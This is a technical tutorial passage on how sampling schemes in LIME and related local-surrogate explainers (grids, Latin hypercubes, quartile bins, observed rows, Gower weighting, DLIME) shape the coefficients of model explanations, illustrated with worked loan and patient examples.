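
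### Varying one feature at a time

The usual way out is to vary one feature while the others keep the instance's values. For ten features and ten values each, this takes 100 queries. The resulting curve is an individual conditional expectation curve, also known as a ceteris paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things equal". For feature j it plots

f(x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, t, xⱼ₊₁, …, x_d)

against t. As Scholbeck and colleagues note in the SIPA paper, averaging these curves over many observations gives a partial dependence curve, which describes the model as a whole. They warn that both kinds of curve extrapolate when features are correlated. A profile for our applicant's income, for instance, keeps debt at 20,000 even where people with that income almost always owe far more.

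The seven points in the first loan example formed exactly this kind of design. They cannot show whether debt matters more at some incomes than at others. Suppose the model contained the extra term

0.05 × (income − 50)/10 × (debt − 20)/10

with both features in thousands. All seven outputs would stay the same, because at each point either income or debt equals the applicant's own value. But for someone with 20,000 less income and 20,000 more debt, the extra term lowers the approval probability by 20 percentage points.

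Profiles can be flat for every feature that matters. For example, suppose a model approves anyone with either a steady job or a co-signer, and an applicant has both. Removing only one does not change the decision, so both features get a coefficient of zero. On the full grid of four combinations, each gets 0.5.

Dandl and colleagues' credit customer shows the difference on real data. If only her age changes, it can be anything from 19 to 75 without changing the risk rating. If only the loan's duration changes, it can be anything from 6 to 44 months. When they allow all the features to change together, the box they find covers only ages 19 to 22 and durations of 26 to 33 months. The one-at-a-time limits therefore cannot be combined into a single region where the rating stays the same. This need not mean that the features interact, since several small effects can add up.

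One-at-a-time points also leave most of the box empty. If the instance is at the centre, they all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the box, and with ten features that ball fills only 0.25% of the volume. In their paper on sensitivity analysis, Scholbeck and colleagues report that such designs are often criticized for leaving important areas unexplored. They also describe the Morris method, an improvement that takes little computation. It changes one feature, then changes the next starting from the resulting point. Repeating this along several paths measures each feature's effect at different values of the other features.

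### From profiles to yes-or-no features

The R package localModel, a variant of LIME, uses ceteris paribus profiles to prepare the features and then changes several features at once. According to ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package*, the package computes a profile for each numerical feature and fits a decision tree of depth at most two to that profile. The tree splits the feature's range into intervals. The new feature is 1 inside the interval chosen for the instance and 0 elsewhere, and the zeros form the baseline.

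The package then makes copies of the instance, picks a random number of features in each copy and switches those features to the baseline. To get real values for querying the model, it draws each one at random from the dataset values in the right group. It then fits a lasso to the outputs. The package's "uniform" setting refers to how it switches the features, and the incomes and debts still come from the data.

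In the loan example, the applicant's profile has approval probabilities of 0.08, 0.44, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80 at incomes of 20,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 80,000. A depth-two tree that minimises squared error on these five points cuts at 30,000 and 55,000, which puts the applicant's income in the middle interval, where the average probability is 0.52. The baseline consists of the other three points, one poorer and two richer, which average 0.53. After the conversion, income therefore gets a coefficient of about −0.01, and the lasso might well drop it, even though the profile rises from 0.08 to 0.80.

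With other data the baseline could contain mostly low incomes, and the coefficient would be large and positive. The profile would be the same in both cases, so it is worth plotting alongside the coefficients.

### Where to put the grid values

An equidistant grid has the same gap between all neighbouring values. A quantile grid has the same number of observations between them, so its values are closer together where there are more data. People like quantiles because outliers affect them less. With the outlier in the bank's records, eleven equidistant incomes run from 20,000 to a million, and only two of them, 20,000 and 118,000, fall among the ordinary applicants. On a quantile grid, the outlier changes only the top value.

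Quantile intervals, which each contain about the same number of observations, give poor resolution where data are sparse. Fritz's *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* shows this with accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that divides a feature's range into intervals and adds up the average change in the model's output across each. The feature is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the output oscillates as the feature increases, with a period of 0.63 units. With 1,000 observations and 100 quantile intervals, the ALE curve follows the oscillations between about 6 and 14 but smooths them away outside that range. The intervals are about 0.08 wide near the mean but more than 1 wide near a value of 3. Equidistant intervals over the same range would be 0.2 wide everywhere, so each oscillation would span about three of them.

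Quantile grids cause another problem when a feature takes only a few distinct values. According to the documentation of Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, quantiles can fall between those values and produce jumps in an ALE plot that obscure the true effect. By default, Alibi uses the distinct observed values as the grid if there are ten or fewer.

The placement of grid values matters especially for tree models, because their output changes only in steps. Suppose a tree's approval probability jumps by 0.4 at some income between 40,000 and 60,000, and the grid has five evenly spaced incomes from 20,000 to 100,000. The surrogate's coefficient is 0.060 per 10,000 wherever the jump falls between 40,000 and 60,000. Under uniform sampling, the coefficient would range from 0.056 for a jump at 40,000 to 0.075 for one at 60,000.

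Narrow steps can vanish from the explanation. Fritz used a model that outputs 10 when the feature is between 4.9 and 5.1 and zero elsewhere. With 20 or 30 intervals between 0 and 10, the ALE curve was flat because both edges of the band fell inside a single interval. The band appeared with 50 intervals.

A grid can also exaggerate the effect of such a band. If the band is moved to between 7.9 and 8.1, a line fitted without a kernel has a slope of 0.07 under uniform sampling. A grid of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 gives a slope of 0.27, because one of its 11 points lands in a band that covers only a fiftieth of the range. Shifting the grid by half a step, to 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, gives a slope of zero.

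For ALE, a finer grid does not always help. In another of Fritz's examples, the size of a step depends on a second feature. With 50 intervals, only two observations determined the estimate of one step, and both happened to come from the region where the step was largest. The estimated drop was 3, and Fritz notes that a slightly different value in one of the two rows would have made it 1. Plain grid sampling avoids this problem because the grid sets the second feature's values.

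### When the grid is too coarse for its kernel

A kernel is supposed to make the surrogate local, but it can only reweight the points that exist. Take a grid with a spacing of 3 and the kernel exp(−D²/(2ν²)) with width ν = 0.5, and put the instance on a grid point. Its nearest neighbour along any axis gets a weight of

exp(−9/0.5) = e⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

The instance has a weight of 1, but a single point cannot determine a slope, so the surrogate's slopes must be estimated from neighbours with almost no weight.

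Plain least squares still gives an answer, because multiplying all the neighbours' weights by the same tiny number does not change the best slopes. In the cubic example the 3-by-3 grid would give roughly (10, −9), which describes changes over three units. Ridge regression, the default in LIME's Python package, behaves very differently. On a grid that is symmetric around the instance, the penalty α multiplies each coefficient by

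S / (S + α), where S = Σ π(z) · (zⱼ − xⱼ)²

Here S is about 2 × 9 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. With α = 1, the coefficient shrinks from 10 to 0.0000027. The explanation would show neither feature as important, even though the model changes steeply three units away in either direction.

The coefficients improve quickly with a wider kernel, and a finer grid also improves them. At ν = 1.5, the nearest neighbours have a weight of 0.14, and on the 3-by-3 grid the penalty shrinks the coefficients by about a quarter. Lowering the penalty brings back the slopes of 10 and −9, but these still do not reflect how the model behaves within three units of the instance.

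Tan and colleagues found the same failure in LIME for images, where the sampling is random. At the default kernel width, an image with just one patch missing has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. With 20 patches, only about two random samples in 100,000 have at most one patch missing, so about nine in ten runs of 5,000 samples would contain no such image. The penalty then dominates the fit, and the explanations come out close to zero. Drawing more random samples eventually solves the problem, whereas repeating a deterministic grid gives the same points again.

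### Latin hypercube designs

Latin hypercube sampling covers each feature's range evenly without requiring every combination of values. To place N points, the analyst divides each feature's range into N equal intervals and picks one value from each interval, at random or at the centre. The analyst then shuffles each feature's values separately and joins one value from each feature to form each point.

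With five points, the incomes might come from intervals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the debts from intervals 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, so each feature has exactly one value in each fifth of its range. The number of points no longer depends on the number of features. With ten features, 5,000 queries give 5,000 different values of each feature, compared with two for a full grid within the same query limit.

Shuffling can pair feature values badly by chance. If the debts came out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, all five points would lie along a diagonal and the surrogate could barely separate the effect of income from that of debt. The correlation between two shuffled features has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.33 for ten points and 0.014 for 5,000. Poor pairings are therefore mainly a danger when only a few queries are practical and the design has to be small.

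A maximin design deals with this by making the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. Trying every arrangement is infeasible, since even ten points in four dimensions have about 10²⁶ arrangements. Kamath starts from a random Latin hypercube and repeatedly swaps one coordinate between two points, keeping the swap if the smallest distance grows. One of the two points must belong to the closest pair, because otherwise the distance between that pair doesn't change. Adding points to a finished design is still awkward, since they disturb the pattern of one point per interval.

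Harada and colleagues compared Latin hypercube sampling with uniform random sampling for their traffic simulator. They trained neural networks to imitate the simulator for Málaga, Stockholm and Paris, using between 1,000 and a million simulated plans. At 10,000 plans, Latin hypercube sampling reduced the average percentage error from 28.8% to 25.4% for Stockholm and from 29.0% to 26.4% for Paris. The improvement for Málaga was smaller and not statistically significant. The root-mean-square error did not improve in any city. With a million plans, the two methods were practically equal. Overall, they found no significant difference between the methods.

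These networks had between 190 and 378 inputs and covered the whole range of plans, so the result does not directly apply to a linear surrogate around one instance. The average score of the simulated plans was also about 1.15 under uniform sampling and 1.07 under the Latin hypercube, even with a million plans. The averages should agree because each point of a Latin hypercube is itself uniformly distributed, so the two samples probably differed in some other way.

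Latin hypercubes are useful for local explanations mainly because they cover the feature ranges evenly with few model queries. But a Latin hypercube over the observed ranges fills the same box as uniform sampling, including corners that contain no data. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses query points with another method, optimal experimental design.

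## What does the explanation reflect when each feature is drawn from its own distribution?

Marginal sampling is the default for tabular data in both LIME packages. Unlike uniform sampling, it puts more query points where a feature has more data. According to a tutorial on nbviewer, the Python package computes the mean, standard deviation and quartiles (the three values that split the data into four groups of equal size) of each numerical feature. For each categorical feature, such as type of housing, it computes the frequency of each value.

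The *LIME* developers' roadmap, which uithub reproduces along with the code, includes finding better ways to sample around a data point in a table. One suggestion is conditional sampling, in which the draw for one feature depends on the others. As of May 2025, the code had last been changed in July 2024, and the package still drew every feature separately.

### Normal draws in the Python package

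The package has two methods for numerical features, and the simpler one doesn't use bins. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's code for tables, this method draws a number from a standard normal distribution for each feature of each query point, multiplies it by the feature's standard deviation and adds the feature's mean. If incomes average 60,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, a draw of 1.5 becomes an income of 90,000. It draws the debt separately. The instance itself replaces the first of the 5,000 query points.

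The package rescales every feature to units of its standard deviation before measuring distances and fitting the surrogate. An income coefficient of 0.05 then means that the surrogate's prediction rises by five percentage points for each additional 20,000 of income, which is one standard deviation.

The setting `sample_around_instance` centres the draws on the instance's value instead of the mean, which can change the explanation a lot. Suppose a model outputs x², where x is one of ten features, measured in standard deviations from its average. The instance has x = 2, where the slope of x² is 4. If the effective distribution is normal, the explanation's coefficient for x is twice the effective mean. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 2.37 here. With this width and draws centred on the data, the effective mean is 0.30, so the coefficient is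 0.60, compared with 4 when the draws are centred on the instance.

The textbook chapter *LIME* calls the default of centring draws on the data problematic, but argues that it is more likely to produce points where the model's prediction differs from the instance's. Without such points, the surrogate has no variation in the predictions to fit. Suppose a model rejects anyone whose income is more than one standard deviation below average, and the applicant being explained has an income two standard deviations above average. About 800 of the 5,000 query points fall below the threshold when draws are centred on the data, compared with about seven when they are centred on the applicant. Centring on an unusual instance also produces points beyond the range of the data. In this example, 16% of them lie more than three standard deviations above average.

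The documentation of LIME lists Latin hypercube sampling as an alternative, with draws from the same normal distributions.

### The default method with bins

Unless the user turns it off, the Python package sorts numerical features into bins, and sampling then works differently:

1. The package splits each numerical feature at its quartiles, which gives four bins.
2. For each feature of each query point, it picks a bin at random. The probability of a bin is its share of the training rows, normally a quarter.
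3. It draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve without the parts outside the bin's limits. The outer bins end at the smallest and largest observed values.
4. It queries the black-box model at the resulting values.
5. For the fit, it replaces each value with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the instance's value and with 0 otherwise.

If the quartiles of income are 45,000, 60,000 and 80,000, our applicant, who earns 50,000, is in the second bin. A query point with an income of 47,000 gets a 1 for income, and one with 83,000 gets a 0. Users can also choose ten bins instead of four, or use a small decision tree to set the bin limits where they best separate the classes.

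`sample_around_instance` has no effect when binning is on, because the code uses that setting only in the branch without bins. Binning is on by default, so someone who changes only `sample_around_instance` gets the same query points as before, without a warning.

The draws also don't exactly match the data within each bin. The package computes the mean and standard deviation of the training values in the bin, uses them for the bell curve, and cuts the curve off at the bin's limits, which moves the average. For example, if a feature follows an exponential distribution (where larger values are steadily rarer) with a mean of 2, the values in the top quarter average 4.8, but the package's draws from that bin average 5.3.

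Outliers make the mismatch worse. In the previous section's bank example, one applicant earns a million and no one else earns more than 120,000. If the other incomes in the top quarter are spread evenly between 80,000 and 120,000, that one income raises the top bin's standard deviation from about 12,000 to 58,000. About 59% of the draws in that bin then exceed every real income except the highest. With the R package's uniform draws, the share is even higher.

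A larger mismatch arises when at least a quarter of the rows share a feature's lowest value. Suppose 30% of a bank's applicants have exactly one loan and nobody has fewer. The lowest bin then contains only the value 1. For a bin of zero width, the code in uithub's copy skips the random draw and returns the standardised value, which is zero, without converting it back to the original scale. About 30% of the query points would therefore have zero loans, although every applicant has at least one. Declaring the feature categorical avoids this.

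### The R package

Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2022) document more choices for the R version in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*. The user can change the number of bins, which is four by default, or spread them evenly over the range of the training data. Without bins, the package draws from a kernel density estimate by default, or from a normal distribution if the user chooses.

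A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every observed value and adds the bumps up, so it can follow a skewed distribution or one with two peaks. Gruber found no drawback except slightly more computation, and used it for most trials because it gave more stable coefficients than bins. The same method applies to every feature, so an analyst can't use a normal distribution for age and a density estimate for income.

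For categorical features, both packages draw each category with its frequency in the training data. Gruber points out that a rare category may then not appear at all. A category with a frequency of one in 10,000 is missing from 5,000 draws about 61% of the time. If the missing category is the instance's own, the only query point that contains it in the Python package is the instance itself. The category's coefficient then depends entirely on that point, and the default ridge penalty roughly halves the coefficient.

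### What the draws keep and lose

The sampling method determines how much of each feature's distribution is preserved. Sampling from a normal distribution preserves the mean and standard deviation but makes every feature bell-shaped. Sampling from quartile bins preserves the share of data in each bin, and sampling from a density estimate preserves most of the distribution's shape.

None of the methods preserves any relationship between features. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.63 in the data but 1.41 in the draws. For a model that relies on this difference, the query points would cover more than twice the realistic range. Separate draws also break exact relationships. If a table lists the amount, duration and monthly payment of each loan, the draws would include payments that do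 not repay the amount. Gruber notes that combinations of categories can also be impossible. A later section discusses whether such points spoil the explanation.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg argue that sampling is meant to explore the model's values near the instance, so it matters little whether the query points follow the data's distribution, and normal draws that mimic it are enough. This is reasonable if the model is close to linear. For curved models, even the shape of a single feature's distribution affects the coefficients, as an example at the end of this section shows.

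Drawing the features independently does make the mathematics simple enough to work out exactly what the default explanation measures.

### A formula for the default explanation

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive an explicit formula for the large-sample limit of the binned coefficients. They assume that the model's outputs are bounded over the range of the data, that each feature has p equally likely bins, and that the sampler draws the features independently. They leave out the ridge penalty and feature selection.

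Write zⱼ for the binned version of feature j, which is 1 when a query point shares the instance's bin and 0 otherwise. The package measures distance on these zeros and ones, so a query point that differs from the instance in m features has a squared distance of m and a weight of

π = exp(−m / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width. Each feature contributes its own factor to this weight, either 1 or exp(−1/(2ν²)). The average factor is

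c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²))

and with d features the average weight is c^d. The limiting coefficient is

βⱼ = [ p²c² · E(π zⱼ f) − pc · E(π f) ] / [ (pc − 1) · c^d ]

where E is the average over the query points.

A simpler form follows because the weight is a product of one factor per feature. The features therefore remain independent under the effective distribution q, and each coefficient is again a covariance divided by a variance. Under q, the instance's bin has probability r = 1/(pc), so zⱼ has variance r(1 − r). Its covariance with f is r(1 − r) times the difference between the model's average output inside the bin and outside it. The factor r(1 − r) cancels, leaving

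βⱼ = E_q[f | zⱼ = 1] − E_q[f | zⱼ = 0]

The coefficient is the average output when feature j falls in the instance's bin, minus the average output when it falls in any other bin.

With a very wide kernel, every weight is close to 1 and q is just the sampling distribution. The average over the other bins can then be written in terms of the overall average, which gives

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f] )

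The default kernel is wide enough for this to be a good approximation in many cases. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), but the code uses 0.75√d. With the code's value, the lowest weight a query point can have is exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, when it differs from the instance in every feature. With ten features, the kernel raises the probability of the instance's bin from 25% to only 27%.

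The factor p/(p − 1) holds for equally likely bins. When many rows share a value, two quartiles can coincide, and the package merges the bins between them. If the instance's bin holds a share s of the training data, the factor becomes 1/(1 − s).

Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants in the top quarter of incomes and 0 for everyone else. The average output is 1/4. For an applicant in the top quarter, the average output within the bin is 1, so the income coefficient is

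4/3 × (1 − 1/4) = 1

For an applicant in any other quarter, the average output within the bin is 0, and the coefficient is

4/3 × (0 − 1/4) = −1/3

The coefficient is −1/3 because one of the three other bins has an output of 1. An applicant just below the threshold gets the same coefficient as the poorest applicant, although a small raise would change the result only for the applicant near the threshold.

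### Reading a binned coefficient

A linear model shows how far these coefficients are from slopes. Suppose the approval probability rises by 0.10 for each standard deviation of income, and incomes follow a normal distribution. Using the average income in each quarter of the data, the formula gives these values:

| Applicant's income quarter | Average income in the bin (standard deviations from the mean) | Income coefficient |
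|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.27 | −0.17 |
| Second | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Highest | 1.27 | 0.17 |

The package's truncated draws make the two outer coefficients about 8% larger. The model has the same slope everywhere, yet the explanation has four different coefficients, two of them negative. A negative coefficient means that the model's output is lower for incomes in the applicant's bin than for incomes outside it. Someone who read the coefficient as a slope would wrongly tell half the applicants that earning more would reduce their probability of approval.

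The coefficient jumps at the edge of a bin. For example, the median income of 60,000 could be a bin edge, with a standard deviation of 20,000. Applicants earning 59,900 and 60,100 then have income coefficients of −0.04 and 0.04, even though their approval probabilities differ by just 0.001.

Two applicants who share a bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise and the one query point that is the instance itself. With four bins per feature, a model has only 16 possible explanations for each output if it has two features, and about a million if it has ten. Each explanation still covers a block of inputs and cannot show any variation within it. In the R package, explanations can change slightly within a bin because the default distance uses the actual values.

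The number of bins can determine whether a feature appears to matter. With five bins instead of four, an average earner is in the middle bin. If the income distribution is symmetric, the average income in that bin equals the overall average, so income's coefficient in the explanation is zero for any linear model, however heavily the model weights income. Garreau and von Luxburg show this kind of cancellation by changing the number of bins from four to five.

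A zero coefficient is therefore ambiguous. Every feature that the model ignores gets one, but so can a feature that the model uses.

### Kernel width and cancellation

The kernel width makes no difference if the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature. The effects of features other than j cancel when the formula subtracts one average from the other. The kernel also gives the same weight to all of a feature's bins except the one containing the instance, so it does not alter the comparison for feature j either. Getting the same coefficients at several widths on such a model therefore does not show that the explanation is local.

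Interactions change this. Suppose the approval probability is normally 0.5. Having an income in the applicant's bin adds 0.3 if debt is also in the applicant's bin and subtracts 0.2 if it is not. The income coefficient averages these two effects, and the kernel width determines how often debt falls in the applicant's bin:

| Kernel width ν | Probability that debt is in the applicant's bin | Income coefficient |
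|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 25% | −0.075 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | 34% | −0.03 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.16 |

At a width of 0.85, income appears not to matter, even though it affects the output at every level of debt. Garreau and von Luxburg describe such sign changes in LIME's default version.

Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, measures distance on the actual values instead of the zeros and ones. The kernel width then matters even for linear models, because the kernel no longer treats the other bins alike. For a linear model with slope a, the coefficient of a feature is

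β = −aθ / (α(1 − α))

Here α is the probability of the instance's bin under the effective normal distribution, and θ is the effective variance times the difference between the densities at the bin's upper and lower limits. If the effective mean is at the midpoint of the bin, the two densities are equal, so θ is zero and the feature disappears from the explanation.

For a standard normal feature and the model f = x, an instance at 0.6 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient is 0.43. At a kernel width of 0.88, the effective mean is in the middle of the bin and the coefficient is zero. At a width of 0.5, the coefficient is −0.25, which is the wrong sign because the model's output always increases with x. The instance is near the upper edge of its bin, so nearby points outside the bin mostly lie above it and have higher outputs. A narrower kernel gives these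 points more relative weight.

The packaged code avoids this problem because its distances depend only on whether a value is inside or outside a bin. The drawback is that an income just outside the bin gets the same distance as one at the other end of the range.

### Trees and bins

Garreau and von Luxburg warn that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models whose output is constant within each region of the input space, such as decision trees and random forests. A tree's thresholds need not match the quartiles that bound LIME's bins, and when a threshold falls inside a bin, the surrogate averages over both sides of it.

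Suppose a tree outputs 1 (approve) for applicants above the 80th percentile of income and 0 (reject) for everyone else, and 80% of the draws in the top bin lie above that threshold. The tree's average output is then 0.8 inside the bin and 0 outside it, so the income coefficient is 0.8. Applicants at the 76th and 90th percentiles are both in the top bin, so both get this coefficient and a surrogate prediction of 0.8, although the tree rejects the first and approves the second.

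The explanation presents the rejected applicant's income as strong support for approval. More query points would not help, because 0.8 is the correct average for the bin. With narrower bins, fewer applicants would have this problem, but each bin would contain fewer query points. Comparing the surrogate's prediction with the tree's output would reveal the error in this case.

### The shape of the fitted distribution

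Without bins, the analyst also has to decide which distribution to fit to each feature. Two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can give very different slopes.

Let f = x², and suppose the feature has an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, as debts might if most people owe little and a few owe a lot. To find the unweighted slope, write x = μ + u, where μ is the mean of the sampling distribution. Then x² = μ² + 2μu + u², and its covariance with x is 2μσ² + E[u³], where σ² is the variance. Dividing by the variance gives

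b = 2μ + E[u³] / σ²

The last term measures skewness, the extent to which one tail is longer than the other. It is zero for every symmetric distribution. For the exponential distribution, σ² = 4 and E[u³] = 16, so the slope is 4 + 16/4 = 8.

| Sampling distribution | Mean | Variance | E[u³] | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Kernel density estimate | 2 | 4.14 | 16 | 7.9 |
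| Fitted normal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uniform on [0, 10] | 5 | 8.33 | 0 | 10 |

The density estimate in the table places a bump with a standard deviation of 0.37, a common rule-of-thumb value, on each of 1,000 observations. The bumps widen the distribution slightly, which lowers the slope from 8 to about 7.9.

The fitted normal distribution matches the real feature's mean and variance exactly, but it halves the slope. About 16% of its draws are negative, where x² falls as x rises, while the real feature is never negative. It also produces too few large values, where x² is steepest. About 1.8% of the real values exceed 8, compared with 0.13% of the normal draws. Uniform sampling produces too many large values. Half its draws exceed 5, compared with 8% of the real values.

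None of the four slopes has to match the model's slope at the instance, which is 2x. At x = 2, the model's slope is 4, which matches the slope under the fitted normal distribution only because this instance is at the mean. At x = 6, the model's slope is 12, and all four unweighted coefficients are too low.

Skewness also affects binned explanations, even for a linear model. With f = x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, and the same exponential feature, the averages in the four quarters of the data are 0.27, 0.95, 2.00 and 4.77. The third equals the overall mean, so an instance in the third quarter gets a coefficient of exactly zero with the default four bins. The package's truncated draws change this coefficient to about −0.17, because they raise the average of the top bin and therefore the average outside the instance's own bin.

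## What does the explanation reflect when the points come from the training data?

Observed rows keep the relationships between features that marginal sampling loses. If debt rises with income in a bank's records, it also rises with income among the query points, and each loan's amount, duration and monthly payment remain consistent. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the choice of neighbourhood determines what an explanation means, because it sets where in the input space the surrogate approximates the model. With observed rows, the surrogate approximates the model in the regions where the training data lie.

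The analyst can use the training rows as they are, select a group of them, or alter them. All three options require the data itself, whereas the Python version of LIME can work from summaries of each feature, which a bank could share without handing over customers' records. The rows don't need known outcomes, since the black-box model supplies the outputs. A bank with 1,000 records can query its model once per record and reuse the outputs for every explanation, while LIME by default makes 5,000 new queries for each applicant.

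The model may have partly memorised the rows it was trained on. In a typical random forest, each training row is used to fit about 63% of the trees, so the forest's output for that row leans towards its recorded outcome. Records held back from training avoid this problem.

### Observed rows weighted by distance

The R package iml has a version of LIME that leaves the rows unchanged. According to R Documentation's *LocalModel*, this has the advantage of following the original data distribution. The source code of *LocalModel* goes through these steps:

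1. It queries the model at every row of the data.
2. It replaces each categorical feature with 1 if the row has the instance's category and 0 otherwise.
3. It gives each row a weight of 1 minus its Gower distance from the instance.
4. It fits a series of lasso regressions with weaker and weaker penalties, and keeps the last one that uses exactly k features. The default is three.
5. It multiplies each coefficient by the instance's own value and reports the result as that feature's effect.

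The last step can change which feature looks more important. In the first loan example, the coefficients per 10,000 were 0.129 for income and −0.140 for debt. The applicant earns 50,000 and owes 20,000, so the effects are 0.65 for income and −0.28 for debt, which makes income look more than twice as influential.

Gower distance handles numerical and categorical features together. For a numerical feature, it divides the difference between two rows by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average of these differences over all features.

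Suppose incomes in the bank's records run from 20,000 to 120,000 and debts from 0 to 50,000. Someone with an income of 90,000 and a debt of 40,000 differs from our applicant by 0.4 of the range in each feature, so their weight is 0.6. Even the most distant combination, an income of 120,000 and a debt of 50,000, has a weight of 0.35. *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns that explanations based on Gower distance tend to be global rather than local because distant points keep some weight.

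The surrogate's slope can differ greatly from the model's slope at the instance. For example, the model f = x² has a slope of 2 at the instance x = 1. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the data, the surrogate's slope is 1 without weights and only 1.2 with Gower weights. If the data also contain nine independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the instance is in the middle of each, the weighted slope falls to 1.01 because x now has only a tenth of the weight in the distance.

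In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper tested Gower distance in the R version of LIME as of July 2019. The test used a model whose slope for one feature changed from −4 to 3 and then to −3 across the feature's range. With Gower distance, LIME produced a global surrogate and did not recover these local slopes.

The setting `gower.power` is meant to control the size of the neighbourhood in iml, but the code doesn't match the manual. According to the manual, the setting raises the proximity to a power, so a value of 2 would reduce the weight of 0.6 to 0.36. The code raises the distance instead, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Increasing the setting therefore makes the explanation less local, contrary to the manual, and a value below 1 narrows the neighbourhood.

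### A feature that stands in for another

Let the model be f = x₁², where x₁ is standard normal. In the data, x₂ equals x₁² plus independent noise with variance 0.1. For example, x₁ could be a patient's temperature relative to normal and x₂ a nurse's severity rating, which rises with both fever and hypothermia. The rating is an input to the model but has no effect on its output.

For a linear surrogate fitted to many such rows without weights, the relevant quantities are

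Var(x₁) = 1 and Var(x₂) = 2 + 0.1 = 2.1
Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[x₁³] = 0
Cov(x₁, f) = E[x₁³] = 0 and Cov(x₂, f) = Var(x₁²) = 2

The two features are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is the feature's covariance with the output divided by the feature's variance. The coefficient is 0 for temperature and 2/2.1 = 0.95 for the rating. If the analyst instead draws the two features independently, the rating is unrelated to the output and both coefficients are zero.

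The surrogate fitted to real rows accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's output. It can help someone find out which patients will get a high score, or whether scores differ between groups when group membership is not an input to the model. But it would mislead someone who wants to lower a score, because changing the rating has no effect on the model's output.

Independent sampling correctly gives the rating no credit. It also gives temperature none, although the output depends only on temperature, because the rising and falling halves of the curve cancel. This surrogate predicts 1 for everyone and explains none of the variation, so a user who checks the fit will at least know not to trust it. For a patient at x₁ = 1.5, the model's slope with respect to temperature is 3, which neither surrogate shows. One extra query that changes only x₂ would help with the rating, because the output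 would stay the same.

Amoukou and Brunel would accept the importance given to the rating. By their standard, a feature should get no importance only if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. Others want explanations to describe only the model. A later section covers this dispute.

### Near-duplicate features

Real data often contain two features that carry almost the same information, such as income before and after tax. A surrogate fitted to observed rows then has trouble dividing the credit between them. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly

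s / √(n(1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of rows and s is the typical size of the surrogate's error. The formula treats those errors as unrelated to the features.

With 200 rows and a typical error of 0.1, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.007 if the features are uncorrelated, but 0.05 if their correlation is 0.99. Even then, the sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of 0.007. The surrogate therefore estimates the combined effect of the two incomes precisely, but not how much each one contributes. If the model were exactly linear, the error would be zero and the surrogate would recover both coefficients.

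This instability appears when the analyst changes which rows are used, for instance by fitting the surrogate to a random half of them. Rerunning the explanation on the same rows won't show it, because the fit will be the same.

A ridge penalty makes the coefficients steadier by splitting the credit. Suppose f = 2x₁, the model ignores x₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.99. With a penalty of 1, the coefficients depend on the number of rows:

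| Number of rows | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

A penalty that has little effect with LIME's 5,000 query points can thus move much of the credit to an unused feature when only 20 rows are available. The lasso tends to favour one of the two features instead. In *Explaining any black box model using real data*, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) used the lasso for a model of cars' fuel efficiency, where weight and engine displacement are correlated. They note that the more important feature gets the larger coefficient. For images they added a ridge penalty, which spreads the weight more evenly over neighbouring pixels.

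### Rows selected by clustering

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, selects a group of rows and ignores the rest. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, designed it for medical diagnosis, where they feared that doctors would not trust explanations that change from run to run. The method has four steps:

1. It starts with every training row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one is left.
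2. It looks for the largest jump in dissimilarity between successive merges and undoes the merges above it. This left two clusters in the breast cancer data, and the authors used two for all three of their datasets.
3. It finds the training row closest to the instance and takes all the rows in that row's cluster.
4. It fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for those rows.

The selected rows keep the correlations within their cluster, which can differ from those in the full data. If one cluster contains mostly rich applicants and the other mostly poor ones, much of the overall correlation between income and debt comes from the difference between the two clusters, so the correlation is weaker within each cluster.

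Zafar and Khan explained one randomly chosen patient ten times for each of six combinations of dataset and model. They compared the sets of selected features using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of features in either set that are not in both. DLIME's average distance was zero for all six combinations. LIME's was between 9% and 18% for random forests and between 39% and 58% for neural networks.

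DLIME scores zero because none of its steps is random. LIME with a fixed random seed would also score zero. Repeating a run doesn't test whether DLIME would give the same explanation with another sample of patients, which matters because some of the samples were small. The hepatitis data had only 80 complete records and up to 20 features. With 80% of the records used for training and split into two equal clusters, each regression would have 32 rows.

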